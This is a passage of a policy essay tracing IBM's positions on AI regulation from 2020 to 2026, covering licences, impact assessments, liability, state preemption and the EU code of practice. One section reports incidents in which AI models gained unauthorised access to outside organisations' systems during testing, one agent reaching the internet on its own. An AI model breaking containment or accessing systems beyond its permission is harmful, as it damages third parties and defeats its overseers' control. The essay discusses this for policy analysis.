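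IBM would gain from rules that left open models free and put many of the duties on the organisations that deploy them. OpenAI might also have gained from licences that its smaller competitors could not get. These interests are a reason to be careful with both companies' predictions, but they aren't evidence of whether licences would shut out small developers.

Open models affect safety as well as the market. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned that a sufficiently powerful system might be too dangerous to publish, and imagined one that could start its own biological laboratory. In her talk, Montgomery argued that openness makes AI safer because universities, regulators and other outsiders can look for flaws. Openness does help people find flaws, but fixing them in copies that other people already have is much harder. Her argument is strongest for models whose worst failures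 are tolerable, which Altman's threshold would exempt anyway.

### Risk before release

Montgomery told Durbin that regulation belongs at the "point of risk", where technology meets society. If nothing dangerous happens before that point, there is little reason to supervise developers while they build and test their models, whether through licences or an agency.

In her written testimony, Montgomery also rejected a pause in AI development because "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". An open letter that spring had asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, and Marcus said that about 27,000 people, including him, had signed it. When Hawley suggested that a pause would give companies time to develop safety standards, Montgomery said she wasn't sure how practical it was, but that companies should be prioritising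 safety protocols anyway.

Hardly anyone in the room defended the pause. Altman preferred safety tests to a pause of fixed length, Booker said that nobody was going to stop, and Marcus said that he had signed the letter in spirit and mainly wanted to hold back very large releases until someone had reviewed them. Altman was more careful than Montgomery, who made a stronger claim about control. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that OpenAI saw no sign that training its next model would itself be dangerous, and added, "But that may happen."

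In 2026 several developers disclosed incidents that had occurred before release. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic announced in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face's systems, and in August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Configuration errors caused the Anthropic and Meta incidents, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

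Montgomery was speaking about the systems of 2023, so these incidents do not prove her wrong about them, but they do show that her claim was a poor basis for lasting policy. Nobody had deployed these models for a client when the harm occurred. The developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A model can therefore be more dangerous in testing than in the version customers get, and rules that begin with deployment do not cover testing.

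Montgomery could reply that testing is a use, and that harm still occurred only when the technology reached somebody outside the laboratory. Congress could preserve the principle of regulating uses by adding high-risk testing to its list of high-risk uses. But the duties would then fall on the developer before release, because of what its model can do. In practice, this would resemble the systemic-risk duties that the EU places on the largest general-purpose models.

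The incidents are weaker evidence for licences than they first appear. A licence to release a model would have come too late to prevent them, as would Marcus's review before a product reaches 100 million people. Some of the tests that went wrong were the kind of safety check that Altman wanted to require. A licence to develop powerful models could have set conditions for containing them, and Altman's opening statement did mention development as well as release. But Congress could require secure testing and incident reporting without making developers get permission to build a model. Enforcing those rules would require a regulator with the power to inspect developers, and a railway or highway agency is unlikely to be suitable.

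The incidents also reopened the question of slowing down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) said that the world would benefit from having, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. A leading developer may have its own reasons to want its competitors to slow down. Coordinating pace differs from the six-month halt that Montgomery rejected, but her doubt about whether a pause was practical applies here too. Companies would need assurance that their rivals were complying, and an advisory Center of Competence with no power to inspect them could not provide it.

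## How IBM's position changed from 2020 to 2026

From 2020 to 2026, IBM consistently argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI. Over that time, it came to oppose licences and state laws more strongly, and it wanted Congress to impose lighter duties on companies than it had before.

| Demand | May and June 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | "Some of them, potentially" | No licensing regime (autumn 2023, repeated in April 2025) |
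| Impact assessments | Required for higher-risk uses | Voluntary, with no mandatory third-party audits (February 2025) |
| Lawsuits | Montgomery first seemed open to a new right to sue, then preferred enforcement by agencies | Developers and deployers should be liable for harm (autumn 2023) |
| State laws | Federal law should override them, the sixth item on a list of seven | A "near-term priority" (February 2025) |

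Hagemann and Leclerc's 2020 paper for IBM relied heavily on standards bodies and on companies' own judgement of risk. In her later Senate testimony, Montgomery asked Congress to define the high-risk uses and require assessments of them. By 2025, IBM's position on this point was again closer to the 2020 paper than to her testimony.

### Licences

By the autumn of 2023, IBM had dropped the qualification in Montgomery's answer to Graham. In an essay IBM published around September, its chief executive, Krishna, wrote that "we should not create a licensing regime for AI". He gave the reasons IBM had already given the White House, mainly that licensing would harm small companies and open-source developers. Politico's *IBM CEO*, based on an interview with him about a month later, noted that his opposition to licences put IBM at odds with competitors such as Microsoft.

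Krishna's statement does not strictly contradict Montgomery's, because he may have been thinking only of a licensing regime for AI in general, not of licences for particular systems, such as one that diagnoses patients. But he made no exception for risky uses, and IBM kept repeating the sentence without one. In April 2025 the Daily Tribune (2025), a newspaper in the Philippines, still reported it as one of the company's three core tenets.

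He also cited chips as a precedent, writing that the United States has never licensed the invention of new ones and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. This supports leaving research free, but it is a poor argument against all licences, because American companies need one to export some advanced chips. IBM deals with those export rules itself, and in February 2025 it asked the government to clarify an exception to them. The comparison also works badly for open models, because customs officers can't stop a download the way they can stop a shipment of chips.

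In 2026 Krishna accepted federal reviews of AI models, which look a little like licensing. The government had begun to examine models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Asked about this in a Fox Business interview that PYMNTS (2026) dated to 5 May, he said the reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgement "within a few days or a few weeks", but not if they turned into a "bloated bureaucracy".

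Such a security review examines the model itself, before anyone knows how every client will use it. Krishna's condition concerned only the review's speed. He did not say whether the government should be able to block a model that failed, a power that would turn the review into a licence. In the same interview he praised banking regulators for regulating the "use case", so he does not seem to have given up IBM's general approach. He may regard national security as a separate matter.

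### Impact assessments

Montgomery had asked the Senate to require impact assessments for higher-risk uses. On 28 February 2025 she signed a letter to the White House science office and the National Science Foundation, which were collecting advice for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The attached submission, IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), listed controls the government could place on the riskiest uses, including "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)", along with bias testing and openness about the results.

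IBM's rejection of third-party audits was a smaller change than it looks, because IBM had never asked for outside audits of its clients' systems. In 2023 Altman wanted independent experts to check the results, but the assessments Montgomery proposed were always the company's own work. The more important change came in 2025, when IBM stopped asking for the assessments to be required by law. Under Montgomery's 2023 rules, a bank that skipped the assessment of its credit model would have broken the law. Under the 2025 proposal the assessment would have been voluntary, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply to the bank's decisions.

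The submission still asked for definitions of high-risk and prohibited uses, and it made the high-risk definition more precise. A "consequential decision" would need to have a material legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer and fall within a specific list of uses. This mostly settles a question Montgomery left open in 2023, when she wanted both a list and a calculation of harm. A restaurant guide that gives dangerous advice about nut allergies would now fall outside the rules unless legislators had listed that use. But if a high-risk label leads mainly to a voluntary assessment, the definition has much less legal effect than before.

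IBM did not explain in the submission why it no longer wanted the assessments to be compulsory. The most obvious explanation is the change of government. In October 2023, Krishna said in *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that IBM was proud to join President Biden at the White House, and he welcomed the order's attention to the safety of foundation models. Sixteen months later, Montgomery praised the Trump administration in her letter and recommended "a permissive regulatory regime" that would bring a "flourishing American Golden Age". The timing and language suggest that IBM may have been asking each government for what it thought that government would grant, though IBM did not say so.

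It is also unclear how far the submission reflected Montgomery's personal views. She signed it for the company, and according to the NACD profile she had recently served as acting head of IBM's government and regulatory affairs worldwide, a job that involves signing what the company has decided.

### Lawsuits

In his opening statement at the hearing, Blumenthal said that making companies responsible for the consequences of their decisions could be "the most powerful tool of all". Hawley later asked why Congress should not simply create a federal right of action so that anyone harmed by AI could sue. When Blumenthal returned to the subject, Montgomery agreed that a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, would fit with a private right of action.

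In her written answers of 5 June 2023, however, Montgomery wanted the rules enforced by agencies with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action". Durbin asked whether she agreed with Altman that AI needed a new liability framework, and she said it did not. She thought judges could work through most questions with existing common law, although an AI system might occasionally cause a harm so new that the law would have to reconsider who pays.

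This may be a considered answer replacing a quick one more than a reversal, since agreeing that two legal ideas fit together is different from asking Congress to adopt them. Still, the practical difference is large. A person injured by an AI system can already sue for negligence in many cases, but has to prove that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. A private right of action would let the same person sue the company for breaching a specific duty in the statute, such as the duty to test for bias. Without it, only an agency could enforce that duty.

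Montgomery wanted AI companies to remain open to some lawsuits, and she opposed extending Section 230 to AI. That provision, part of a 1996 law, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. IBM had supported reforming it.

Krishna gave liability a much more central role. In his essay, he asked Congress to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable. He wrote that a software developer whose financial algorithm promoted fraud should be liable for the harm, and that an employer should not escape a discrimination charge just because it had used AI. He told Politico that being "legally liable for what you create" tends to produce a lot more accountability. He admitted that this position did not make him popular with everyone in the industry.

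This sounds tougher than Montgomery's answers, but the two are compatible, because developers can be liable under existing law. Krishna did not say how Congress should enforce the accountability he wanted, and he did not call for a private right of action. He said IBM would face some legal risk, but a limited one, because it mostly builds models for other businesses, which have their own financial reasons to obey the law. Models such as ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 were open to a much wider range of users. Liability would therefore have cost IBM less than its rivals, and the absence of licences would also have helped it. There is still a case for the proposal, because a developer is often the only party able to fix a flaw in its model.

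By October 2025 Krishna was again pointing to existing law. When Axios asked him in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* which AI regulations the federal government should impose, he answered that laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance already covered a great deal of misuse, and he named no new rule.

### State laws

Montgomery's June 2023 list already included federal preemption of state laws "addressing similar concerns". It also included impact assessments, disclosure and guidance on high-risk uses, so under her proposals Congress would have replaced state rules with national ones.

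IBM's 2025 submission introduced federal preemption of state AI laws with the words "perhaps most importantly". It described a "deluge" of state bills with conflicting definitions and obligations, some of which could take effect as soon as 2026, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a federal law that would override them. The reason IBM gave is plausible, since a firm that sells the same hiring software in fifty states has good grounds to prefer a single definition of a high-risk use. But IBM now had a much more limited federal law in mind. It treated preemption as essential, but said only that the law "could also include reasonable guardrails" where existing law had gaps.

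Congress soon considered preemption without a national standard. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Krishna told Axios that he was "actually sorry" about the defeat and, in the same answer, that IBM had been advocating federal legislation. The moratorium was an odd substitute for such legislation, because it would have stopped states from filling gaps in existing law without requiring Congress to fill them. Montgomery's 2023 answers had treated those gaps as a real problem.

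### What stayed the same

IBM kept the tool analogy almost unchanged. It wrote in February 2025 that "we do not regulate the underlying tools", only how people use them. David Cox, who leads AI model development at IBM Research, made the same argument before a Senate banking subcommittee on 30 July. He said in *Testimony of David Cox* (2025) that the law should treat a model that summarises financial filings differently from one that trades on its own. He also wanted Congress to rely on existing regulators, as Montgomery had.

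Cox's comparison to a Swiss Army knife, though, fits IBM's case less well than Montgomery's comparison to a wrench. He explained that developers of older AI systems had to collect data and train a model for each task, usually from scratch. With a large language model, a few sentences of instruction may be enough. This is good for IBM's clients, but it weakens one argument for precision regulation. A regulator could hope to keep a list of AI uses when each new one took months and cost a lot of money, but now a bank employee can create one in an afternoon, perhaps without telling the compliance department.

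IBM also continued to support disclosure rules. The 2025 submission asked for requirements that people be told when they are dealing with AI and that developers reveal which datasets they used to train a model. Cox told the senators that few developers of language models were fully open about their training data, and that banks and their regulators had a legitimate need to know. IBM discloses a good deal about its own Granite models, which Cox said ranked first among comparable developers' models in Stanford University's transparency rankings. A disclosure rule would have put more pressure on IBM's competitors than on IBM.

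Even here, IBM was inconsistent about whether it wanted to require these practices or encourage them. Elsewhere in the submission, it spoke of "incentivizing" good governance of training data. Cox put his proposal under the heading of transparency requirements, but then said companies should be able to "apply best practices" to find out what data went into a model and what decisions it influenced.

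The submission makes one concession that goes beyond Montgomery's Senate testimony. IBM wrote that "novel regulatory approaches may be warranted at some point" for the potential risks of foundation models, but immediately added that an imprecise approach would be too dangerous to try. In 2023 Montgomery had called it a serious error to regulate the technology apart from its application, so IBM had at least moved from opposing such regulation on principle to treating it as a question of timing. It did not say what evidence would show that the time had come.

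IBM cited research by RAND, a policy institute, to argue that leading models gave would-be biological attackers nothing they could not find with a search engine. That evidence was already ageing. RAND had published it in early 2024, so it could show only what models of that period could do. A policy of waiting for evidence needs someone to keep repeating such tests on new models, preferably with access to them before release.

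### IBM in Europe

IBM cooperated with much heavier rules in the European Union than the ones it was asking for in the United States. When the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, Montgomery praised it in an IBM press release as "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and welcomed its risk-based approach. Later that year, in a policy agenda reported in TechFinitive's *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative*, IBM urged European leaders to focus on making the Act work in practice.

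The Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply to IBM, and its *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* names Granite as an example of such a model. IBM signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models in the summer of 2025, and the European Commission lists it among the signatories. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all of them, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those whose models may pose systemic risks. Meta, which founded the AI Alliance with IBM, refused to sign the code.

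Signing probably required little of IBM. Its Granite models are fairly small, so the safety chapter is unlikely to apply to them, and the company already published much of what the transparency chapter covers. Signing does show that IBM could accept rules on the model itself, at least where the law already existed and the alternative was to prove compliance in some other way.

### Montgomery's last statements

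Montgomery still described regulation as urgent in 2024, her last full year at IBM. In April, *IBM Privacy Head Says AI Needs Transparency To Be Trusted* (Albarazi, 2024) reported that she wanted open-source models and swift rules to protect elections, creators and the public. A month later she attended the AI summit in Seoul, where IBM joined a corporate pledge on AI safety. Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President* reported that she said trustworthy AI required effective regulation and an open community.

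Montgomery's last known statement on how governments should regulate AI is the letter of 28 February 2025. She left IBM that May for General Motors, where her work includes data and AI governance. The IAPP listed her as a speaker at its AI governance conference in September 2025 and still listed General Motors as her employer in February 2026. *AI Risks, Ethics & Law*, an episode of IBM's podcast Making Data Simple, introduces her by her new title, but it repeats an older interview. Krishna and Cox have spoken for IBM since she left, and their statements can't be taken as her views.

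### American law in 2026

Lawmakers have moved towards requiring the outside audits that IBM opposed, but for the largest AI models rather than for high-risk uses. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) wrote in July that Illinois had enacted the country's first law requiring annual third-party audits of large-scale AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would also require such audits for developers of the most advanced models. IBM objected in 2025 to compulsory audits in general, but its examples concerned high-risk uses, where its clients would have paid for the audits, whereas audits of the largest models would fall mostly on its competitors.

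The draft separates developers from deployers, as IBM had long recommended. Beier and MacCarthy called that distinction a loophole, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both build models and offer them to the public, and could shift responsibility between the two roles. Beier and MacCarthy would put the duties on whoever provides the model to the public. Their criticism is fair for a chatbot that its own developer runs. It is weaker for a bank that buys a model from IBM and adapts it, because the two companies control different parts of the system.

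Neither measure amounts to a licence. Beier and MacCarthy wanted to go further and require a licence for every frontier model (the most advanced models) after an independent audit of cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of human control. To prevent delay, a model would be approved automatically if officials did not act by a deadline. That would address Krishna's concern about slow reviews, but not his objection to licences.

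Meanwhile, the executive branch had found a way to block models without a new law. According to Beier and MacCarthy, the Trump administration used its export control powers to impose a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They called the administration's approach a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". In 2025, IBM had asked the same administration to apply export controls to hardware, not to model weights or software.

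Beier and MacCarthy wanted Congress to curb that power by holding export controls on AI to the same standards as the rest of the new federal law. They argued that the administration would otherwise ignore the law and pursue its own short-term aims. They also asked for much narrower preemption than IBM did. Federal law would override state law on existential risks from biological weapons and cybersecurity, while state consumer protection, data privacy and tort law would stay in force until Congress had settled the wider question. A company that sells hiring software in fifty states would gain little from such narrow preemption.
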